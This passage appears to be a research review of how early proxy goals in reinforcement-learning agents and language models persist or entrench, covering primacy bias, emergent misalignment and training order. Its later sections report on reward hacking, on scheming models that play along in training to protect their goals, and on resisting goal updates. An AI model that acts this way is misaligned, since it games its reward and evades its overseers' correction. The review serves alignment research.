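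In another task, however, random actions did not prevent the problem. The agent had to pick up a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end, and it learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it had the key. The tasks are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies with evidence of policy confounding, and in earlier work agents had used cues such as timers or their own posture.

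An agent that follows a proxy goal can similarly limit what it learns from a distinguishing level. In the dish task, the episode ends when the mouse reaches the dish, so a mouse that goes straight there gets no reward and never discovers that the cheese would have earned one. In the corner task, the mouse has up to 128 steps and might still come across the cheese. This difference cannot be the deciding factor, though, because agents trained on random levels learned the true goal with a smaller share of distinguishing levels in the dish task than in the corner task. Still, an adversary can only provide more distinguishing levels, and the agent has to try the right actions in them.

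### Distinguishing levels early or late in training

None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning the proxy first. In the coin and maze experiments, both cues were usually present from the start, and the mix of levels stayed fixed during each run except where the adversary selected them. The thresholds therefore show how the result depends on the disagreement rate and on salience.

An early proxy can give way when disagreements are common. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) put the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. Their agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went directly to the cheese. Each change came with a sharp fall in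 regret and a rise in a measure of the policy's complexity. Their theory predicts this progression from simple policies to more complex ones that earn more reward. However, about two thirds of episodes contradicted the proxy, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where only 1 per cent do.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, came closer to testing a late correction. They trained agents in mazes with cheese in or near the top right corner and paused training after two thirds of the 75 million steps. They then ran the agents in mazes with cheese anywhere, asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to compare pairs of attempts, and fitted a new reward function to its answers. Training resumed with this reward in the original mazes. For seven of the ten sizes of corner region, this improved performance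 over ordinary training when the cheese was elsewhere, with the largest gain for size 4. It didn't help agents trained with cheese always in the corner itself.

So an agent's goal can still change after 50 million steps of training that favoured a proxy. However, Nait El Barj and Sautory changed the reward rather than the levels, and they did not try the same correction earlier in training. *CoinRun* describes another late intervention, in which an agent continued learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. The agent learned to go back for coins that the standard agent missed. This experiment also used a special training method and did not compare early and late exposure.

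No published study appears to have moved a fixed set of distinguishing levels to the beginning or end of training. More generally, Brown and Young note that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's later behaviour. A suitable experiment would train three groups of agents on the same levels, with the distinguishing ones in the first half of training for one group, in the second half for another and spread throughout for the third.

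In the two-cue critic, the timing of disagreements would make no difference, because only their number matters. With 100 disagreements in 10,000 updates, a step size of 0.01 and equally salient cues, the proxy ends with a weight of about 0.07 under all three schedules. A policy that learns from reward could respond differently. If the proxy is four times as salient as the intended goal, 5,000 updates without a disagreement would leave the agent following the proxy in 96 per cent of conflicts. The average correction from a disagreement would then be about a seventh of what an undecided agent receives. If distinguishing levels were less effective late in training than early, that would be evidence that the order of learning itself helps to entrench a proxy goal.

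## Early experience and later learning, from Atari agents to language models

A proxy goal could be harder to correct late in training than early simply because the network has become worse at learning. This lasting harm from early training data is called primacy bias. It fits the first of the three meanings of entrenchment, slower learning of something new, and an agent can have it without still pursuing an old goal.

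### Training too hard on the first data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the term "primacy bias" from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to generalise from the first facts they meet and pay less attention to later ones. They demonstrated the effect by training a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores an agent's experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. SAC normally makes one update per step. In one condition, the team let the agent collect 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent had still not recovered.

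An agent that performs badly also collects poor data, so the team tested whether the data or the network was causing the problem. They gave a new agent with random weights the stored experience of an agent that had learned poorly because it made nine updates per step. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible, so the experience was good enough and the old network had failed to learn from it. A mouse that always runs to the dish has a different problem, because it never collects the evidence that cheese earns a reward.

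A replay buffer can also give early experience extra weight. SAC keeps all its experience and samples it uniformly, so by step T it has trained on the experience from step s a number of times proportional to ln(T/s). By the end of a million-step run, the agent has trained on the experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as on that from step 500,000.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some of the network's layers to random weights and kept the replay buffer. They tested this with SAC, SPR and DrQ.

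| Method and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen as images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results, and Atari and robot scores use different scales. For SAC, the confidence intervals with and without resets overlap. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. They made little difference on a task the agent already learned reliably. Periodically emptying the buffer seriously hurt performance, because it left the agent with nothing to relearn from.

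Resetting a whole network also removes any credit a cue gained by coming first. But if the buffer contains few cases where a proxy fails, the new network will probably learn the proxy again. Nikishin and colleagues did not test which features their agents relied on, so the higher scores are evidence that the agents learned better, but not that credit shifted.

### What goes wrong in the network

Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which the network fits its early data too closely to learn well from later data. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues dispute this in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024). They repeated the experiment on a simpler task with 1,000 steps of experience and up to 100,000 early updates. More early updates delayed later learning. Agents could still recover, though some got stuck.

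The critic's predictions had become enormous, even for situations in its training data, where an overfitted critic would have been accurate. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the problem starts when the critic overestimates the value of actions the agent has never tried. Bootstrapping spreads these overestimates to other predictions, and the optimiser's momentum amplifies them. The team supports this explanation by showing that the predictions grew much less when the actor was kept close to actions already in the buffer. Rescaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length stopped the growth, and after 100,000 early updates the agent began learning immediately, without a reset.

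This mechanism is almost the opposite of blocking, in which a critic learns little because its error is already small. Here the critic has huge errors and must unlearn them before the agent can improve. The problem can also start after the early data, since in ordinary training with 32 updates per step, the predictions started to diverge at arbitrary times.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. One suspected cause is dormant neurons, units that respond little or not at all to any input. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports finding them in agents during training and tests a remedy called ReDo, which periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so they don't disturb the network's output at first. ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant units and improved the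 agents' performance.

A network may also keep learning but stop changing its features. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, connect this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later performs well on new ones. They studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 117 from a fifth of all possible pairs. It typically got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps but took far longer to do well on the rest, because it first had to replace its initial features with more useful ones. They conjecture that a network has to go through the same process to replace features left over from earlier training, and that primacy bias occurs when it fails to.

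The size of the weights affects whether this process restarts. In a network whose output stays the same when all its weights are multiplied by the same number, a step matters only relative to the length of the weight vector. The effective learning rate is

η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam

If the weights grow to three times their original length, steps of the same size have a third or a ninth of their original effect. Lyle and colleagues therefore held the length of the weights fixed and periodically raised the learning rate. This sped up grokking and improved results in image classification with a growing data set and in reinforcement learning. Each increase has to be temporary because a network needs small steps for fine adjustments.

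Large steps also made Lubana and colleagues' image networks rely less on an old cue, but it is uncertain whether raising the effective learning rate would similarly weaken an agent's old goal.

### Reinforcement learning from a pretrained start

Language models begin reinforcement learning after long training on text, which might limit what they learn from rewards. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They first ran a small experiment where they could control the pretraining.

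Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common than others. In the main setting, the most common digit made up about 41 per cent of the images and the rarest under 3 per cent. The network then learned from rewards for correct answers, on data that favoured the common digits, favoured the rare ones or contained all of them equally. They compared it with a network that started with random weights and also learned from rewards.

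The main measure was coverage, or Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 128. Coverage shrank in the pretrained networks but not in the randomly initialised ones. Training on rare digits raised coverage at first, but then the pretrained network began to forget the common digits. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

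The team then calculated what published language models would output if training had only reweighted the features of each one's starting model. This approximation was close for all four models trained with RLVR, with a mismatch (KL divergence) of 0.04 to 0.125. For two models trained on example answers, the mismatch was 12.7 and 17.9. Internal features had also changed much less in the RLVR models. The published models differed in their data as well as their training method, so the method alone may not explain the contrast.

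The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Its success rate rose clearly on easy problems but hardly at all on hard ones, even when it trained only on the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of problems in three other sets that it solved within 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
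| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage best, but the gains over the original model are small and come from a single run. A second model, from the Llama family, lost coverage on two of the three sets even when it trained only on hard problems. When the team trained the first model on hard problems for four times as long, it solved more problems that the original model could not solve but lost the ability to solve easier ones.

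Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to features fixed in pretraining, but the training method could also explain it. The method compares 16 answers to each problem, and the model learns nothing when all of them fail. That happens 85 per cent of the time if the model's success rate is 1 per cent, but almost never at a success rate of 50 per cent. Even a network with perfectly flexible features would therefore learn hard problems slowly. The digit experiment has a similar weakness, because a pretrained network starts out confident as well as experienced, and the earlier two-action example showed that reward corrects confident mistakes slowly.

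A model may keep its old features and still change its goal. Kirichenko and colleagues redirected networks from a misleading feature to the correct one by retraining only the last layer. A language model could similarly switch to a better goal without new features if pretraining had already given it a way to represent that goal. If it had not, the fact that its features change only slightly could be an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so we can't tell from their results which case is more common.

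### Model size and the order of training data

Larger networks may be less sensitive to the order of training. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained pairs of networks of the same size N. One network in each pair started with data from the target task and the other with different data. Both then had the same second phase, dominated by the target task. Harwani and Zheng define primacy sensitivity as the gap in loss on the target task that remains after long training:

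Δ(N) = lim [loss(other data first) − loss(target data first)]

In the first experiments, small image networks learned to recognise handwritten characters or items of clothing. The other data were images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000. A quarter of the second-phase updates used a new set of randomly labelled images. Narrow networks that had started with random labels ended up clearly worse at the target task. This gap shrank sharply as the networks became wider and almost disappeared in the widest ones.

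After the second phase, the networks gave few of the answers they had memorised in the first. In the narrow networks, the early training therefore had little visible effect on behaviour but still harmed the new learning. Harwani and Zheng compared the most active units at the end of each phase and found more overlap in narrow networks, which suggests that these had to reuse units shaped by the random labels, while wide networks could rely more on other units. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not intervene on the units.

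The team then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of each model's training used English, computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was the same for all the models, and three quarters of it was in English. At every size, the models that started with something other than English were worse at predicting English text at the end of training than those that started with English.

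The models in this comparison differed in how much English they were trained on, as well as when. The billion-parameter models were trained for 86,000 updates. Those that started with English had about 75,000 updates on English text, while the others had only about 32,000. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for the models to largely converge. But the largest model was trained on only 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so more English would probably have helped it regardless of the order.

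The results are also weaker evidence about the effect of model size than they may seem. Harwani and Zheng trained larger models for longer so that these models would not have more spare capacity for their task than the smaller ones. But the largest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest and less than five times as many updates. Its remaining gap could be due to limited capacity, as Harwani and Zheng suggest, or to too little training on English. The image experiments are better evidence on size because all the networks had the same training, which continued until their accuracy levelled off.

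To reduce the harm, Harwani and Zheng used a method they call exposure therapy, which replaced 30 per cent of all updates with updates on a fixed sample of the English data from the start of training. It improved the models' predictions of English in every combination they tested, and their average performance on English and the other data. In smaller experiments on text classification, larger models needed less of this early exposure. The method resembles spreading distinguishing levels throughout an agent's training instead of saving them for the end. However, it also raised the share of English updates from 37.5 to about 56 per cent, so part of the benefit may again come from the amount of English data rather than its timing.

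The second phase normally included some of the early data, which helped the network retain what it had learned from that data. Harwani and Zheng removed the early data from the second phase in a test with 100-million-parameter models that learned English first. Exposure therapy then made little difference to later learning of code and mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish. Some models largely forgot English when it no longer appeared. Early learning was therefore more likely to survive if later training continued to reward it.

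### Pretraining text about AI systems

These studies measure how well a network learns, not what goals it acquires. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying goals by testing whether a language model that reads about misbehaving AI systems becomes more likely to choose such behaviour. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and other documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved as their developers intended in one set of documents but not in the other.

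The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One question asked the model to imagine designing its successor and to choose between making it faithful to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own. The team had written the extra documents around 2,671 of these questions and kept the rest separate.

After pretraining, all the models went through the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions the documents covered. For the last column, the models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

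| Extra text | When it appeared | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Misaligned AI | throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI | last 9 per cent | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned AI | short extra stage at the end | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI | throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI | last 9 per cent | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AI | short extra stage at the end | 0.9 | 9.4 |

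Text about aligned AI had a large effect, which survived the further training. It also lowered the rate on the separate questions, from 40 to 6 per cent before further training. Removing most of the ordinary text about AI had a smaller effect on the questions in the table, lowering the rates to 31 per cent before further training and 28 per cent after.

The timing results do not look like primacy bias. Before further training, extra text had the largest effect when it came last, even though models that received it throughout had trained on about ten times as much of it. After further training, the models trained on text about misaligned AI throughout made fewer misaligned choices than those given no extra text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. They have no clear explanation for why the rate of misaligned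 choices in the model trained on such text throughout had already started falling during the last part of pretraining, when the proportion of these documents had not changed.

The experiment cannot isolate the influence of what a model learns first, because no model was trained on the extra text only at the beginning. The further training also did little to contradict the earlier text, since its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour.

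Each kind of pretraining had only one run, and none of the models went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model's choice between two written answers is also weak evidence of how it would act on its own. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size. This is compatible with Harwani and Zheng's finding that large networks learn new tasks more easily after unhelpful early training. A network with spare capacity may be able to add new behaviour without overwriting the old.

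### Misaligned behaviour behind contextual triggers

Text about well-behaved AI did not protect Tice and colleagues' models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training on good behaviour removes this tendency.

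Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In half of the tests, they also told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a text string in Python. This instruction was harmless, but it made the question look more like the insecure-code data.

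After 10,000 conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is about ten answers in 2,400 across the three training runs, and they were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. The team found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of conversations. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misaligned behaviour remained after about 43,000 conversations.

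This is evidence of survival in behaviour, the second meaning of entrenchment, and ordinary tests would have missed it. As with the box in Lubana and colleagues' photographs, the old behaviour returned when its cue did. But the second-stage conversations looked very different from the coding tasks, so they gave the models little reason to change how they behaved in a coding context. Dubiński and colleagues did not include secure answers to the same coding tasks in the second stage, and such answers would have contradicted the first stage directly.

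A model can also learn to tie bad behaviour to a context without any change in training order. In another experiment, the team mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes, so fish perfectly predicted whether a recipe was harmful. With 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip.

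Mixing also left far more misaligned behaviour than training in sequence. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of a mixed data set, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with the coding instruction, compared with 0.41 per cent when the model was trained on the code first and then on 10,000 conversations. The two experiments may have used different amounts of each kind of data, but such a large difference suggests that the insecure code had less influence because it came first.

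## The argument that goals learned early protect themselves

In most of the experiments so far, an early goal or habit survived because later training did little to oppose it. Some AI safety researchers think that a more capable agent could keep an early goal even against training that would otherwise change it. They argue that an agent learns simple proxies before it can represent the goal its designers intend, and that it faces little pressure to change once those proxies earn reward. If the agent can plan, they say, it may then avoid experiences that would change what it pursues.

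In the first two steps, the old goal persists passively, which requires no foresight. In the third, the agent actively protects the goal, so it must be able to predict the results of its actions and, in some versions of the argument, how training will change the agent. Because a goal can persist passively, its survival alone does not show that the agent protects it.

### Why the first goals may be proxies

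The most detailed version of the argument is shard theory, a research programme about how rewards shape what people and AI systems come to value. *Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, starts from the idea that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A shard is a group of such computations that steers behaviour in particular situations. The overview gives the example of a baby who happens to get a red lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn reward signal, which strengthens the baby's tendency to reach for red disks. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the reward also strengthens the tendency to cry, and the two tendencies join into a larger shard that responds to more situations.

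A shard can respond only to features that the network already detects. An agent that doesn't represent what its designers want can't have a shard for that goal, but it can have one for red disks or right-hand walls. The overview predicts that a simple agent will acquire many proxies, because every feature it can represent gains some influence if pursuing it brings a little extra reward. By the same reasoning, the intended goal should gain influence once the agent can represent it, but only if pursuing it earns reward that the proxies don't already collect.

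This first step is less convincing for language models, which may learn to represent the intended goal from text before reinforcement learning begins. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that intended motivations could have an early advantage if developers make them very salient to the model, such as through a written specification. A proxy might still prevail because it earns more reward, but the model would not have learned it first.

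Much of the evidence for shard theory comes from people. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* tentatively accepts that people learn most of their values during their lives, but warns that evolution may have given the brain learning biases that are hard to reproduce in a machine. It also reports that surprising and testable predictions about ordinary policy-gradient agents are hard to derive from the theory.

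### Persistence without foresight

An agent can keep an old goal without doing anything to protect it. *Disentangling Shard Theory* describes an extreme case in which someone replaces the reward with a constant zero. With some algorithms, the policy then stops changing, so the agent carries on as before. Brown and Young's maze agents were in a milder version of this situation, since nothing in their second stage penalised the old goal.

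Whether a habit survives training that never directly contradicts it can depend on the size of the updates. In the tests described in *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, large updates often removed a bad habit from language models when small ones did not, even if the training with small updates was proportionally longer. A habit that survives small updates may therefore be easier to remove than it seems.

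Later training can also enlarge an early lead. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), an agent chooses among several actions with a softmax policy. As before, the exact gradient changes each action's score in proportion to its probability π_i times its advantage r_i − r̄, where r_i is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If two actions share the highest reward r, the log of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate (π₁ − π₂)(r − r̄). The more probable action's lead therefore grows as long as the agent sometimes takes an action with a lower reward.

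Suppose an agent fails 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of its successes come from one strategy and 40 per cent from another that earns the same reward. By the time the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, the first strategy accounts for 82 per cent of the successes, and at a success rate of 99 per cent it accounts for 92 per cent. In the earlier policy example with two redundant cues and no entropy bonus, the late cue's share rose slowly towards a half. The agent in that example could use both cues at once, whereas each attempt here uses only one strategy.

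Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, which adds randomness. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that started with equal probabilities for the two best actions often ended up strongly favouring one, depending on which they happened to try early. The effect was larger with bigger steps and fewer attempts per update.

One theoretical reason to doubt that training order matters much is that, in a linearised network, an example pushes the weights in nearly the same direction whenever it appears. Order could still matter in reinforcement learning, because an agent's early goal affects which examples it gets.

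### Does the best-rewarded goal win in the end?

Training still favours an alternative wherever a proxy earns less reward than that alternative. Geodesic illustrates this with an agent that can do a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, for a reward of 1. If the exploit is rare at first, the agent learns the faithful solution, but it eventually switches to the exploit when trained with the exact gradient.

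The switch may take a long time. With a step size of 0.01, if an agent has settled on the faithful solution and tries the exploit in 1 per cent of attempts, the exploit overtakes the faithful solution after about 27,000 updates. If the agent tries it in 0.1 per cent of attempts, the switch takes about 250,000 updates. The starting point therefore determines how long the first solution lasts, and it can also determine which solution the agent ends up with if training stops before the switch.

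*The behavioral selection model* turns this objection into a general method. It treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, each of which gains influence if the actions it produces are rewarded. To predict which patterns will dominate, one first asks which would earn the most reward. History matters mainly as a starting bias, like a prior in Bayesian inference, and longer training can outweigh some of these biases.

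*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how large a starting disadvantage training can overcome. In the model, an agent can succeed at a task either by reasoning about what will be rewarded or by using a habit specific to that task. If the reasoning gives better results on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the habits do, it prevails once training includes enough different tasks. This holds even if the reasoning is very rare at the start, but the number of tasks needed rises roughly as a power of its rarity. A varied set of tasks could therefore overcome the head start of early habits. However, the model assumes that practising either the habits or the reasoning does not improve the other, and its predictions still need testing on real language models.

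People who stress the role of training history reply that reward can select only behaviour that the agent tries. *The behavioral selection model* gives a supporting example: an agent might try a crude way of cheating early in training, be penalised a few times and never cheat again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. The post concedes that its method would not be very helpful if motivations formed mainly this way. It adds that many current models probably finish training without discovering some forms of cheating that would have increased their reward.

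*Disentangling Shard Theory* takes a position between the two. It agrees that the whole course of training, not just the reward function, determines what an agent becomes. But if training keeps raising an agent's reward, anyone who expects the agent to miss a highly rewarded action has to explain why training wouldn't find it. Active protection is one possible explanation.

### Avoiding experiences that would change a goal

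In the *Shard Theory* overview, a student turns down a place at a top law school for fear of becoming more egotistical there. The student's other values prevail while they are still strong enough. According to the overview, most people similarly avoid heroin, despite knowing that it is intensely rewarding, because they predict that they would care less about everything else after taking it. An agent can protect its values in this way only if it can predict how an experience would change its later choices.

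The protection can also fail. The overview describes someone who carefully avoids bars but binges once a drink is in front of them. The drink activates the shard that the person's other values had kept inactive.

In a note on shard theory, Peli Grietzer describes a form of resistance that requires less foresight. Someone who cares about mathematics and studies it every evening tries ketamine before one session. The evening is fun, which makes taking the drug again slightly more likely, but the person also learns that it ruins the studying. If they care enough about mathematics, this knowledge stops them from trying it again. They can resist without predicting any change in their values because a single experience can change what they expect from the drug much more than it changes their habits.

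Grietzer proposed testing the idea in a game that rewards an agent for jumping high. After some training, the designers add potions that raise or lower the height the agent can reach. They then introduce a green potion that lowers the agent's jumps but multiplies its reward by enough that it earns more overall. Grietzer tentatively predicted that the agent would try green potions and then avoid them. But the outcome might depend on whether the agent learns to associate the potion with poor jumping before the extra reward makes drinking it a habit. When a reader later asked about the results, Grietzer had not yet run the experiment.

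An agent with a bootstrapped critic could avoid green potions in this game for a while without any planning, so avoidance alone would not show that the agent was protecting a goal. Its critic would have learned that weak jumping predicts low reward, so drinking the potion would produce a negative error until the critic learned about the multiplier. If the agent stopped drinking the potion before then, the mistake could last. An experimenter could check for this by occasionally making the agent drink it. If the agent still avoided the potion after its critic had learned the true reward, that would be better evidence for Grietzer's explanation.

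Another example from debates about shard theory is an agent that has always earned 1 point for raspberries. Its designers then add a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. The agent might predict that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze, so it never receives the 100 points and gets no update that would change its goal.

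Critics object that an agent able to predict this update should also be able to predict the 100 points, and would pursue them. Defenders reply that a planning agent judges its plans by a learned estimate of value, which may still favour raspberries. But programs such as MuZero and EfficientZero, which search for actions with high predicted value, also train that estimate on reward. Once such a program could predict the 100 points, its estimate should soon reflect them. The defence therefore requires an agent that understands how training affects it but still judges plans by an estimate that does not yet reflect what it knows about reward.

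*Disentangling Shard Theory* raises the possibility that planning even weakens early goals. An agent that plans well for a few outcomes closely tied to reward might unlearn its older habits because they no longer help.

### Goals formed before and after an agent understands training

In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model that seeks high reward during training to gain power later. Such a model needs situational awareness, which includes understanding that it is in training and how training works. It also needs a beyond-episode goal, meaning that it cares about results after the episode, the period whose outcomes affect its updates. Finally, it must conclude that getting reward now will serve this goal best.

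Carlsmith distinguishes beyond-episode goals that form before situational awareness from those that form after it. Suppose designers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode, and it learns to want as many coins as possible over all time. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the model can give up coins now to get more later. Designers can give it that choice, for example between 5 coins now and 10 in a later episode, and penalise it for choosing the 10.

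If the model does not yet understand training, it takes the 10 coins and the penalty weakens its goal, which is a form of unblocking. A model that does understand training might take the 5 coins because it has worked out that taking the 10 would change its goal. Its goal would still differ from the designers', but its behaviour would no longer reveal the difference, so the update would not correct it.

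Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about removing goals that form early, as long as designers act before the model understands its training. Such goals may also reduce reward during ordinary training, without any special test. For instance, a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might spend them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. It is uncertain whether ordinary training and deliberate tests would reliably remove these goals, because the tests may not be varied enough and a goal may survive training despite some loss of reward.

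A model could therefore come to protect an early proxy goal that at first merely persisted. The proxy only has to last until the model understands its training well enough to protect it. In the two-cue critic with a disagreement rate of 1 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the old cue still has 82 per cent of its weight after 1,000 updates. A similar delay in a more capable model could give it enough time to reach that understanding. The order of learning may be less favourable in language models, which can read about AI training before reinforcement learning starts, so any goals they acquire during reinforcement learning could form after situational awareness.

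Carlsmith also considers a model that is curious only about what it can learn within an episode, and whose curiosity reduces its reward somewhat. Once the model understands training, updates could replace this curiosity with a goal that earns more reward. They could also extend the curiosity beyond the episode, so that the model seeks reward now to satisfy its curiosity later. Carlsmith does not rule out this second change, but he doubts that gradient descent could easily make it, because each small step has to increase reward, and caring about a slightly longer period might not be enough to make the model seek reward for this purpose.

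But playing along might not preserve the original goal. *The behavioral selection model* points out that a model that always seeks reward in training never uses the parts of its network that would make it act differently. Those parts could degrade, leaving a model that only seeks reward. A model could also mistake a test for a real opportunity to pursue its goal, and training would then penalise what it did.

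There is some evidence that capable models act to preserve their values during training. But the researcher Nathan Hu also sees support for the view that long-run incentives matter more than initial conditions, especially in less capable models.

A model might also revise its goals by thinking about them. Carlsmith describes how a model with a jumble of impulses to collect coins could reflect on them and decide that it really wants coins over all time. Reflection could equally lead it to a short-term goal, as it does for many people. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motivations, and that the original behavioral selection model leaves them out. If so, early goals might matter mostly as material for reflection.

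### Instilling good goals first

The mechanisms that preserve a bad early goal could also preserve a good one, which some researchers see as a reason to instil good goals before intensive reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research, which is looking for good starting points for that training, says the field has not yet seriously tested how well a "basin of alignment" would withstand it. The *Shard Theory* overview expresses the hope that even a few human values among many alien ones would influence what an advanced agent does, as its shards bargain with one another.

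The strongest argument for this proposal concerns motives that do not affect reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that many motives can produce the same rewarded actions, so developers could influence a model's motives without asking it to give up any reward. Geodesic's model shows how an early influence might last. If one pattern of thought is aligned with the designers' intentions and another is not, but both lead to the same actions in training, both earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start takes over. The training curves look identical either way, and the difference appears only in new situations.

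A good goal is in a weaker position if the reward is flawed. A proxy loses reward in cases where the reward correctly reflects what the designers want, but a flawed reward also creates cases where the intended goal loses reward. In Geodesic's example of the scoring flaw, the model learned the faithful solution early, but enough training replaced it. *The behavioral selection model* likewise argues that if disobeying instructions sometimes earns more reward, training works against a model that means to follow them. Developers can correct the reward. They can also change the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour counts as obedience, a technique called inoculation prompting.

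The results so far are mixed. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI had lasting effects but, as O'Brien notes, did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* warns that a model's character may drift during heavy reinforcement learning, and calls the evidence for its own approach suggestive rather than decisive.

If developers made an early goal resistant to change, any mistake in it would also be harder to correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) instead proposes a way to turn almost any goal into a version that accepts updates, observing that many partly learned goals give an agent a reason to avoid them. The method uses the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty. It aims to remove the incentive to resist updates without making the agent worse at its task, so that designers could still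 change a goal they had instilled early.
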